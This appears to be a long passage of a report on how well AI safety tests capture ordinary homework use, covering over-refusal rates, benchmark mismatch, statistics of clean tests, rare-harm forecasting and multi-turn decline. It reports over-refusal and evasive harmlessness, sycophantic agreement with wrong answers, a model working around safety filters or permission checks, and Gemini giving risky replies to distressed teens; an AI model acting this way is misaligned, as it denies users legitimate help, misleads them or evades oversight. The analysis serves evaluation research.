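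Refusing never counts as a failure in an attack test. In Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 tests, the hardest models to break were those that wrote 16 replies and showed the tester only the two that scored as least harmful. The researchers noticed that these models tended to be harmless by being evasive, which would frustrate a student.

Separate tests of needless refusals now cover part of this problem. SSP-Bench has 684 harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The questions are generated with a target length of mostly 8 to 15 words and without phrases such as "for my thesis", so they resemble pasted questions without the quiz labels. On average, models refused 16.3% of the questions about hate and discrimination, 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, and 3.3% of those about illegal activities. A history worksheet may therefore get more needless refusals than one about drug laws.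 Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

The scores also depend on who or what assigns them. Deniz and colleagues had two judge models label the same replies to harmful prompts. One labeled 42% of GPT-4o's replies safe and the other 93%, although the two ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. The more lenient judge had no category for harassment, among other things. It might label a plain insult to a student safe, though probably not a message telling him to die.

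### Why testers look for the worst cases

The best argument for attack tests is that they find far more failures for the same effort. A 35% success rate in 38,961 attempts comes to about 13,600 successful attacks. If one ordinary homework session in 10,000 went badly wrong (an invented figure), 38,961 sessions would produce about four failures. The failures testers look for can also be much more serious than a lost quiz point, since one useful answer about a weapon could contribute to many deaths.

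Attackers can also keep trying, while a student normally asks each quiz question once. OpenAI accounts for this when testing GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns. If an attacker is given *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would pass a test of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

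There is also good evidence that easy tests can hide serious weaknesses. Five widely used models scored at least 93% on an older set of fixed safety tests but handled fewer than 70% of SSP-Bench's new prompts safely. Using worksheet questions instead of the new prompts would have left those weaknesses hidden.

However, we can't predict a model's behavior on everyday tasks from its resistance to attacks. In SSP-Bench's privacy tests, GPT-5 revealed none of the private details when its instructions set out a strict privacy policy, but it repeated them 93.4% of the time when asked to reword a document that contained them. Rewording is an ordinary task, much like "put in paragraph form". Whether this was harmful is debatable, since someone who pastes in a letter to have it reworded probably wants to keep the names.

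The older safety ranking had a similar problem. It averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their output contains harmful language. The combined ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking on SSP-Bench's new prompts (−0.016), while the seven refusal tests alone had a correlation of 0.67. Checking for harmful language is less useful for finding models that help attackers, but it is the kind of test that would catch an insult in reply to a quiz question.

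It therefore makes sense to keep human testers on attacks and use programs to check ordinary sessions. A program can send thousands of worksheet questions and flag insults, refusals and wrong multiple-choice answers without using much of an expert's time. Even if it found little, the result would put an upper limit on how common these failures are.

### A test of Gemini with student accounts

Some testers do look at how students use chatbots. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Gemini K–12, the version of Gemini that Google offers to schools. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests with student accounts, including accounts for under-18s. The testers tried essays, problem sets and uploaded worksheets, as well as questions about mental health, sex and drugs, in both short and long conversations.

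They rated the overall risk as high. Safety and performance could decline when users built complicated scenarios or tried different personas over many turns. Gemini also followed tangents and could lose track of the original question when helping with schoolwork. This finding is the most relevant to question runs, and it resembles the confusion Microsoft described in Bing. However, Gemini was generally accurate on mathematics and basic science, and it ended conversations it found unsafe, so the user had to start a new chat.

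In one test, a user with an under-18 account made a statement about self-harm, and Gemini responded appropriately. In the next exchange, it provided a detailed list of poisonous household chemicals. That list would have been a good answer to a home-safety worksheet and would rightly have passed a single-turn test, but the user's previous message made it dangerous. Gemini failed to take that message into account even though it came only one exchange earlier.

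The assessment clearly shows that some people do test chatbots on schoolwork, but it relies on selected examples and risk ratings, so we can't work out how often an ordinary homework session fails. Many of the worst examples also involve a tester playing a student in distress, and someone pasting in quiz questions usually doesn't reveal any distress.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Gemini's version for teenagers found that the chatbot handled short, obvious prompts well but failed in longer, subtler conversations. The report described these longer conversations as "exactly how teens actually interact with chatbots". Most logged conversations are short, though the description may be true of teenagers looking for emotional support.

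One of the 2025 tests combined schoolwork with a warning sign. The tester, playing a student who hadn't slept for days, said she was on top of the world and would ace her chemistry exam. Gemini had responded appropriately to her earlier messages about sleep, but now it praised her energy and offered to help her prepare. A test that scored only the study advice would have missed the problem.

### What companies report about ordinary use

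The system cards that companies publish with new models include some tests based on everyday use, but little about homework. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports results for users under 18 in six areas, none of which is schoolwork: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods or dangerous activities. Like the company's other tests based on real use, these focus on difficult cases.

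OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. This shows that a company can check a model on a large amount of everyday work. A similar test with homework would need a different scoring rule, since a model answering a worksheet has few chances to exceed its permissions or delete someone's files.

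No heading in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions students or homework. The safety chapter covers harmful and harmless requests, child safety, mental health and bias, while a separate part on honesty covers wrong answers. There, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, declined to answer factual questions less often than the previous Mythos model. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, so students who don't check their answers would submit more of both.

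Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use new models. It found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. That is a useful estimate from real work, but it covers only a few kinds of misbehavior, mostly by a model acting on a computer. It doesn't measure how often the model insults a user or gets a quiz question wrong.

Companies tend to update their conversation tests in response to changes in how attackers behave. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it changed its multi-turn tests to keep up with "evolving threat vectors and adversarial behaviors". Changes in how students use chatbots would be another reason to update the tests.

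Anthropic expects the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless requests, which could affect students with security coursework. But a flagged request doesn't always end in a refusal. According to a notice to developers quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another model, Opus 4.8, takes over when Fable 5's cybersecurity or biology filters flag a request. A student whose biology question set off the filter could still get an answer, so a test that counted only refusals would miss the false alarm.

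## A measured gap between safety benchmarks and everyday questions

Red-team prompts look very different from homework questions, but a few examples can't show how large the difference is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures it by comparing two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. The measurement is cruder than it sounds. The paper also works out what a test with no failures can prove, which applies directly to question runs.

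### AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests phrased as instructions. According to *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), an attack counts as successful if the model's response carries out the request.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is newer and broader than AdvBench. The team used GPT-4 to summarize the use policies of four AI companies, then wrote requests by hand for things that would break laws or widely held norms. Of the 400 text requests, 200 stand alone like AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with background material, such as a profile of a voter the model is supposed to mislead.

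*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the requests, without their background material, average about 18 tokens and that the longest has 39. A pasted question with four answer options could easily be longer. The paper also notes that HarmBench leaves out requests with a plausible innocent use. That makes sense in a test of refusals, because it's often unclear whether a model should refuse such a request. But it would exclude the quiz question about household cleaners, which has an obvious innocent use.

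### What the similarity score captures

Kaur sampled the real messages at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared texts in two ways. One method, TF-IDF, compares words and word pairs, giving more weight to those that are rare across the collection. The other uses embeddings, as Clio does, so it can detect similar meanings in different words. On both scales, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0.

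Benchmark prompts had a similarity to one another of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. Their similarity to real messages was less than a third of that, at 0.057 and 0.055 respectively.

These scores depend on a question's subject and wording, not on who is asking or whether a model would answer it badly. A quiz question about poisons would probably score closer to the benchmarks than one about cells, even if both came from the same worksheet.

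The comparison also lacks a baseline, because Kaur doesn't report how similar the real messages are to one another. People ask chatbots about everything from linked lists to birthday poems, so two random messages probably have little in common. If their similarity is also around 0.05, the low score mostly shows how varied ordinary use is, and almost any specialized collection would give the same result. Even a safety test made entirely of biology homework could fail this comparison, because its questions would resemble one another far more than they resemble ordinary messages.

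Kaur also calculated statistical distances between the whole collections. The benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.020 from the real messages and 0.014 to 0.022 from each other. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks don't reflect a common picture of real use. But AdvBench is about as far from HarmBench as from everyday chat, which makes its distance from everyday chat look less remarkable.

The method's biggest limitation for studying question runs is that it compares single prompts. Kaur used only the first message of each conversation and removed duplicates, so a run of forty pasted questions would contribute one message at most, and "add more" would hardly ever appear. Including every message wouldn't solve the problem, because shuffling messages across chats wouldn't change the scores. The comparison is good evidence that AdvBench and HarmBench prompts differ from the ones people usually type,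 but it isn't evidence about sequences of prompts.

### Far from ordinary use, perhaps close to attacks

Kaur interprets the gap cautiously because LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly shows ordinary use, which is only part of what a chatbot receives. Other users want help with something harmful, and some attack the model with role-play, encoded text or unusual languages. A benchmark could be far from ordinary messages but close to real attacks, "which is what its designers intend". Mazeika and colleagues do say that HarmBench is about malicious use.

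Researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks to check whether the benchmarks resemble them, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Such a collection would help with attacks, but even a perfect one would not include everyday questions such as homework.

Collections of ordinary messages also become outdated. The messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M date from 2023, and *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that the vocabulary, topics and grammar of text change over time, and that models do best when their training and test data come from neighboring periods. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained 81 models and tested them in 192 situations where the prompts came from a later time, another group of users or another region.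 The models followed instructions less well, especially with users from other groups and regions. The study measured answer quality rather than safety, but it suggests that a different mix of prompts can make a real difference.

### Why a clean result doesn't carry over

Kaur's stronger argument doesn't depend on any similarity score. If a model produces no harm in a large number of prompts drawn from *Q*, the mix of inputs in the test, then harm is probably rare under *Q*. But this result puts no upper limit on harm under *P*, the mix in actual use, unless we assume something that links the two mixes.

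Suppose an assistant always insults the user after the twentieth pasted question in a session, and at no other time. Testing it with single prompts would reveal no harm, whether there were 520 prompts or 52 million. If everyone used the assistant for twenty-question worksheets, pasting one question at a time, every session would end in an insult.

This point about logic doesn't make such an assistant likely. People often make linking assumptions, and many are reasonable. One is that a model trained not to write abuse on request won't write it unasked either, but Gemini's reply to the Michigan student is a reason not to rely on that assumption completely.

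A numerical link can be fairly weak and still be useful. Suppose the model treats an input the same way in the test and in use, and no kind of input is more than *c* times as common in use as in the test. Then

harm rate under *P* ≤ *c* × harm rate under *Q*.

If question runs are 1% of the test and 10% of use, and nothing else is more underrepresented, *c* is 10. An upper limit of 0.06% in the test then becomes 0.6% in use. No value of *c* is large enough for AdvBench, because it contains none of the worksheet questions that people send.

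Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest a related correction for each category of harm:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use.

A model that refuses 98% of requests in a rare category may thus expose fewer people to harm than one that refuses 99% in a common category. We can't apply the formula to question runs because we have neither a benchmark that contains them nor a count of how common they are. The formula also treats every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, which would make no sense for a biology quiz. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks with prompts fixed in advance. Just five covered well-documented problems from other areas of machine learning, such as distribution mismatch.

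Assuming that prompts on the same subject are interchangeable is also risky. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful query could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A model's refusal to explain how to make a toxic gas is therefore weak evidence of how it will answer the worksheet question about household cleaners.

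### How often a test misses a rare harm

A test with exactly the right mix of prompts can still be too small to catch rare harms, as the arithmetic for the Gemini reply showed. If the harm rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent prompts produce no harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Kaur calculated this chance for benchmarks of different sizes. The largest test suite in the paper has 2,100 items.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
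|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

A model that gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass a test the size of AdvBench 59.4% of the time. The chance that a passing model is unsafe is different, because it also depends on how common unsafe models are.

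Suppose we think a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 prompts without harm, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, it falls to about 7%. Kaur uses such results to defend benchmarks against the view that they are nearly worthless. Benchmarks work well for common harms and badly for rare ones, and a laboratory can calculate which case applies before it runs the test.

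The formula also gives an upper limit on the harm rate after a clean test. Setting the chance of a clean result to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 520 prompts the limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful reply more than 95% of the time.

As with SSP-Bench, a clean result depends partly on the scoring rule. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applied the scoring rules of several benchmarks to the same prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions collection. The collection's own rule labeled 97% of the replies unsafe, while the rule from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, labeled about 12%.

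### A hypothetical test with 50 question runs

Suppose a company tests an assistant on 5,000 realistic conversations and sees no harm. With 95% confidence, the harm rate for conversations of this kind is below about 0.06%. Now suppose only 50 of the 5,000 were question runs, each with 20 questions.

| Type of conversation | Number tested | Harmful | Upper limit on harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 5,000 | 0 | 0.06% |
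| Question runs only | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |

The company can only rule out that more than about one run in 17 goes wrong. The other 4,950 conversations don't lower this limit unless the company assumes that question runs are no more dangerous than other chats, which may well be true but is what the test was supposed to find out.

At the 65,000 question runs a day used as an illustration earlier, a 5.8% failure rate would mean about 3,800 bad sessions a day, though the real number might be zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same kind of multiplication and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures.

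A small risk per reply also adds up within a run. If 1 reply in 100,000 is harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in a run of 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20 ≈ 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing a single case, the company would need

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0002) ≈ 15,000 runs.

The 50 runs in its test had about a 1% chance of including one.

Those 15,000 runs contain 300,000 replies. If each reply is equally likely to fail regardless of what came before, 300,000 single prompts would work just as well and use much less compute, because the model wouldn't have to process the growing history. But if failures happen only after a long history, single prompts won't find them, however many are run.

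### Counting runs or counting replies

The calculation for 20 replies assumes that they are independent, and replies in the same run may not be. An assistant that becomes hostile at turn 12 may still be hostile at turn 13. Kaur discusses a standard correction for groups of related prompts, which divides the number of observations by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With 20 replies per run and an invented correlation of 0.1, this comes to 2.9, so 300,000 replies would be worth only about 103,000 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation.

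Benchmarks have a similar problem when their prompts are nearly identical. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, a set of 200 harm queries contained so many near-duplicates that it was equivalent to only 162 distinct ones. All the repetition came from one of the four sources, a collection of questions about laboratory protocols.

Anthropic reported in 2023 that its model Claude 2 gave at least one response judged worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. It sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many of those were judged worse. As Kaur points out, we can use this to estimate the share of prompts that cause trouble, but not the share of replies, and replies are what users receive. For question runs, a company should publish both the number of runs with at least one harmful reply and the total number of harmful replies,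 because ten harmful replies in one run would suggest a different problem from one in each of ten runs.

### Forecasting failures that never appeared

Testers would not need to run 15,000 sessions to see one failure if they could detect near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this. The method is the best reply to the complaint that benchmarks are too small.

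It relies on the randomness in a model's replies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, by one reply per prompt contradicted the majority verdict from 20 replies about 7.5% of the time. Because replies vary, Jones and colleagues estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that it produces the behavior in question. In most of their experiments, they calculated how likely the model was to write one particular harmful answer, so they could measure a tiny probability without the model having to write that answer.

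They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries.

For instance, suppose 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^−5. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 5, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10^−4.2, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−3.5, or 1 in 3,000. Testers could therefore predict a fairly serious risk from 1,000 queries, even if none of them produced a harmful answer.

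Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third of forecasts were too low. They also got good results on less hostile material, when forecasting which developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

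This could allow researchers to test question runs with much less work. They could collect a thousand real runs and calculate, after each question, the probability that the reply begins with an insult. If the highest probabilities rose quickly between 100 runs and 1,000, there would be reason to worry about a million runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that could make the probabilities used in such forecasts more accurate.

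### When the sample has the wrong mix

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same mix, and they note that they didn't study what happens otherwise. A forecast based on AdvBench would therefore apply to billions of AdvBench-like requests, and extrapolating to even more requests would not make it cover worksheet questions.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested how accurate the forecast is when the sample is incomplete. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. When the sample contained only the mildest kind of attempt to extract the password and the later prompts were of other kinds, the average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. This means the typical error grew from a factor of about 60 to a factor of about 5,000. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases, so it usually underestimated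 the risk.

Even a random sample from the right mix of prompts can underestimate the worst case. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They used 44 random prompts to forecast the worst case in larger random samples of the same collection. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast was too low at some sample sizes. Each model's largest underestimate was by a factor of between 5 and 246. The small sample makes this a harsh test, since Jones and colleagues used at least 100 queries, but the probability measured is close to what a researcher would want to measure for hostile replies to homework questions.

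One reason for such errors is that a small sample may miss a rare but risky kind of input. If that kind makes up a share *ε* of all inputs, a random sample of *m* inputs misses it with probability (1 − *ε*)^*m*, the same formula as for a clean test. About 90% of random samples of 1,000 sessions would miss a kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 sessions. If testers deliberately leave out question runs, every sample will miss them.

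Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two mixes of inputs can be extremely close by standard measures of distance and still have very different worst cases. They move a tiny share of one mix, 2 in *N*, to a much riskier kind of input. For large *N* the distance between the two mixes is almost zero, but at least one of *N* users will probably meet the risky kind. One of these measures is closely related to one that Kaur used, so a benchmark that was much closer to ordinary use in Kaur's comparison could still lack the one kind of session that goes wrong.

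Training the model to fail more predictably reduced the errors. This worked about as well when the two mixes differed, but only because the training included samples of the later prompts. Nobody outside the companies seems to have many such samples for question runs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoid much of the problem by replaying real ChatGPT conversations. However, the lowest rate of new misbehavior they expected to detect was about 0.003%, three times the rate per reply in the hypothetical test.

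## Experiments on many questions in one conversation

Only a controlled experiment can show whether the earlier conversation caused a model to fail, because replaying real chats shows just how often it fails. No published experiment seems to test this for a complete question run. Such an experiment would need pasted questions, commands such as "add more", changes of topic and a score for harmful replies. Several experiments include one or two of these.

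*Persistent Retrieval for Conversational Agents* (2026) has one of the longest lists of separate questions, with 57 put to a model, each as its own turn in one growing conversation. It was designed to study how efficiently the model looks up records, so it reports no harm rate. The paper also notes that the questions always came in the same order, so a drop near the end could just mean that the last questions were harder. The same problem would affect a test with worksheets, so testers should shuffle the questions or ask each one both early and late.

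### How often models fail without any history

A model can also get a question right in one chat and wrong in the next by chance. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four. Given several tries, the 18 models could solve nearly all of them, but their answers were much less consistent between tries or when a question changed slightly. The inconsistency was mostly in basic visual perception, so models would probably be more consistent on a plain-text worksheet.

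Small error rates add up over a worksheet. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time (an invented figure) and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 40 questions right is

0.97^40 ≈ 0.30.

About seven in ten worksheets would contain a mistake even if the student opened a new chat for every question. If the student asks all the questions in one conversation, the share with a mistake has to be higher than that before an experiment can attribute the difference to the conversation.

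### Separate questions, one after another

The experiment most like a question run is in *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models collections of existing questions one by one, keeping the models' answers in the conversation. For each model and collection, they ran 100 conversations of 20 alternating user and model turns. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all fairly small.

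In one version, they ordered the questions so that neighbors were similar, as on a worksheet about a single topic. In the other, they shuffled them. They then checked whether a behavior, such as a wrong answer, was more likely right after another case of the same behavior. Their measure is

P(wrong after wrong) + P(right after right),

which equals 1 if the previous answer makes no difference and rises toward 2 as the model gets stuck in one state.

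Similar questions may also be similarly hard, which would produce clusters of errors even if the conversation had no influence. To check for this, Simhi and colleagues compared Llama's replies to the same question after different previous replies. The last column of the table gives the same sum for that check.

| Behavior and question collection | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous reply (Llama only) |
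|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The similarity of the questions probably explains much of the strong habits that models appear to have in the first column, especially when refusing. Most of that pattern disappears in the other two columns. The previous reply still seems to have a smaller effect, mainly on refusals in one collection and on agreement with the user.

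Errors that cluster don't have to be more numerous. If *r* is the chance of a right answer after a right one and *w* the chance of a wrong answer after a wrong one, the long-run share of wrong answers is

(1 − *r*) / ((1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)).

For TriviaQA, *r* was 0.68 and *w* was 0.44 with similar questions, which gives 36% wrong answers. With shuffled questions, *r* was 0.65 and *w* was 0.36, which gives 35%. The calculation is rough because these values are averages over three models. With similar questions, a student would get a few more very good and very bad worksheets, but about the same average score.

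GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed equally weak effects on factual questions, with sums between 1.02 and 1.14. Simhi and colleagues didn't test refusals on these two models, because the companies' filters would have interfered.

The experiment doesn't compare the results with questions asked in a fresh chat, so it can't show whether the conversation made the models worse overall. It also doesn't include commands or leftover quiz text.

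Students could also paste a whole worksheet into one message. *REST* (2025) tested this format on 34 reasoning models, with up to 12 easy math problems or five hard ones in a single prompt. Raising the output limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 barely changed the scores, so the models weren't just running out of space. But a prompt with 12 problems has no earlier turns, so this design is better for studying how a model divides its effort than what happens at turn 40.

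### Changing the topic

Microsoft explained Bing's trouble partly by saying that long sessions can confuse a model about which question it is answering. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, made an early attempt to measure this kind of confusion. They gave models a conversation about one task and then switched to another, testing 15 such switches across five datasets. Many of the switches made performance significantly worse, though the models tested are now old.

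The measured harm from switching tasks within a conversation depends on the baseline. Gupta and colleagues compared a model's performance after a switch with its performance with no history. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), which studied models that also handle images, compared it with performance after examples from the same task. Suppose a model scores 80% in a new chat, 85% after ten similar questions, and 80% after ten unrelated ones. The switch causes no loss by the first comparison and a relative loss of about 6% by the second. A student deciding whether to open a new chat for the next worksheet needs the first comparison.

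In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues at Netflix (2026) tested whether ten models notice a change of topic. They joined the openings of unrelated conversations and, at each user message, asked the model whether the topic had changed and which earlier turns still mattered. In conversations made of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly listed earlier turns as relevant at 88% of the topic changes, and GPT-4o-mini at 45%. The reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so at less than 1%.

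In personal chats, o3 carried over old turns at 31% of the topic changes, and most models were worse at detecting late changes than early ones. A phrase announcing the new topic helped. A pasted heading such as "Question 1" might help in the same way, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't score the answers, and a model that wrongly lists an old turn as relevant could still answer the new question correctly.

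### Instructions that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) is often cited for the claim that models get worse in conversation. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models got everything in one message. The models often went wrong early and didn't recover.

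This is a large effect, but a pasted question is normally complete when it arrives. The result is more relevant to the start of the Gemini chat, where the student named three terms that the essay answer had to include only in his third message, after the model had already committed to an answer.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models do worse over several turns because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. Training results support this. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to reproduce in conversation what they could already do with a complete prompt, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-prompt performance. Having several turns therefore doesn't inevitably cause the drop in performance.

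### A model's own earlier answers

By turn 40 of a question run, the model has written most of the text in its input. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own earlier replies help or hurt. They took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 turns and had four models reply with the full history or with parts of it removed. GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

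This is useful evidence about homework because the researchers selected conversations by keywords that included "homework", "quiz" and "exam", along with many unrelated to school. When they read 50 of the conversations, one of the three types they found was a series of loosely related questions that each stood alone. Across the dataset, 36.4% of the later user messages were complete requests. For these messages, removing the model's earlier answers made little difference to the quality of the next reply, for both GPT-5.2 and the small Qwen3-4B. Most pasted questions are also complete requests, so earlier answers probably don't improve or worsen the replies much.

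A command such as "Add more" makes no sense without the answer it refers to, but replies based on only the last exchange were often about as good as replies based on the whole conversation.

A model labeled 14.3% of 729 GPT-5.2 replies as "context pollution", where an error, piece of code or style from an earlier answer spread into a later one. Most commonly, GPT-5.2 stuck to its earlier approach and missed part of the new instruction. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with random text of the same length, the problem disappeared in every case they rechecked. They take this as evidence that the content of the answers matters more than the length of the conversation. They are probably right, but the result was almost inevitable, since a model can't repeat an invented fact from an answer that has been removed.

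A mistake can also make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models repeatedly looked up numbers and added them to a running total. Errors in the history led to more errors. Asking the model to check its work didn't fully solve the problem, but removing older turns from the input helped. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the same weakness, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, as many current models do.

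*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports the sharpest decline. In conversations of 100 turns, each user message updated something like a warehouse inventory and asked a question about it. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B started at about 60% accuracy and fell to about 10% after turn 20. Harder questions didn't cause the fall, because accuracy after turn 20 was still only 10% to 14% in conversations where the questions stayed easy. In those conversations, accuracy was 82% to 86% when the model got a correct summary of the inventory instead of the full history.

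This result is less alarming for students because worksheet questions don't build on each other as inventory questions do. A model that miscounts a delivery at turn 7 may get every later stock question wrong, whereas a wrong answer about osmosis doesn't change the right answer about vaccines. Şenol also notes that the summary does three things at the same time: it shortens the input, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies a correct count. The experiment therefore can't separate these causes. The models also weren't the strongest available, and the questions were too easy to test the newer Gemma 4 31B.

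Şenol also found that as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, its repeated replies to the same message became slightly more alike, and the reasoning within each reply stayed about as coherent. A student who judged answers by how confident and orderly they looked would have had little warning that accuracy was falling. This result may apply more widely.

To find out which earlier answer causes a problem, researchers can change one answer at a time and replay the user's later messages. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) calls this method Turn Surgery. A researcher could try it on the Gemini homework chat by correcting the wrong answer in message 9 and seeing whether anything changes at message 20.

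### More turns with nothing in them

Neergaard and colleagues asked three small models 999 yes/no questions, either alone or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 earlier turns. Neutral turns did little harm. When the earlier turns were just procedural confirmations, all three models became more accurate as the number of turns grew. Misleading turns made Qwen2.5 less accurate and less likely to say "I don't know", so its wrong answers became harder to spot.

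Results look worse with real follow-up questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on series of questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. But a patient's third question may be harder than the first, or depend on details that the model has misunderstood. GPT-5 scored slightly higher after the third question, so its decline didn't continue with each turn.

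### Asking again until the answer changes

The student in the 141-turn session got ChatGPT to abandon a correct answer by objecting and repeating the question. Newer experiments show that models other than old versions of ChatGPT also give in. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) presented the options of medical multiple-choice questions over several turns instead of all at once, so models had to stick to a correct answer when incorrect suggestions followed. On one set of questions, 14 of 17 models were less accurate than when they saw all the options together. Qwen 3 32B's accuracy fell by 40 to 60 percentage points, and it did worse than random guessing.

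The experiment by Simhi and colleagues suggests that agreeing with one wrong answer may make a model more likely to agree with another. In one collection, the user claims to be an expert, gives a wrong answer and asks whether the model agrees. When similar questions came in a row, the models agreed 25% of the time right after agreeing with another wrong answer, compared with 11% after disagreeing.

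Repeated questioning doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models over ten turns of simple follow-up prompts, and GPT-4.1-nano became more accurate on one very difficult test. When most first answers are wrong, a model has more wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil.

All this matters only to students who object or ask again, and the students in the chat logs rarely objected.

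### Does the model stay in character?

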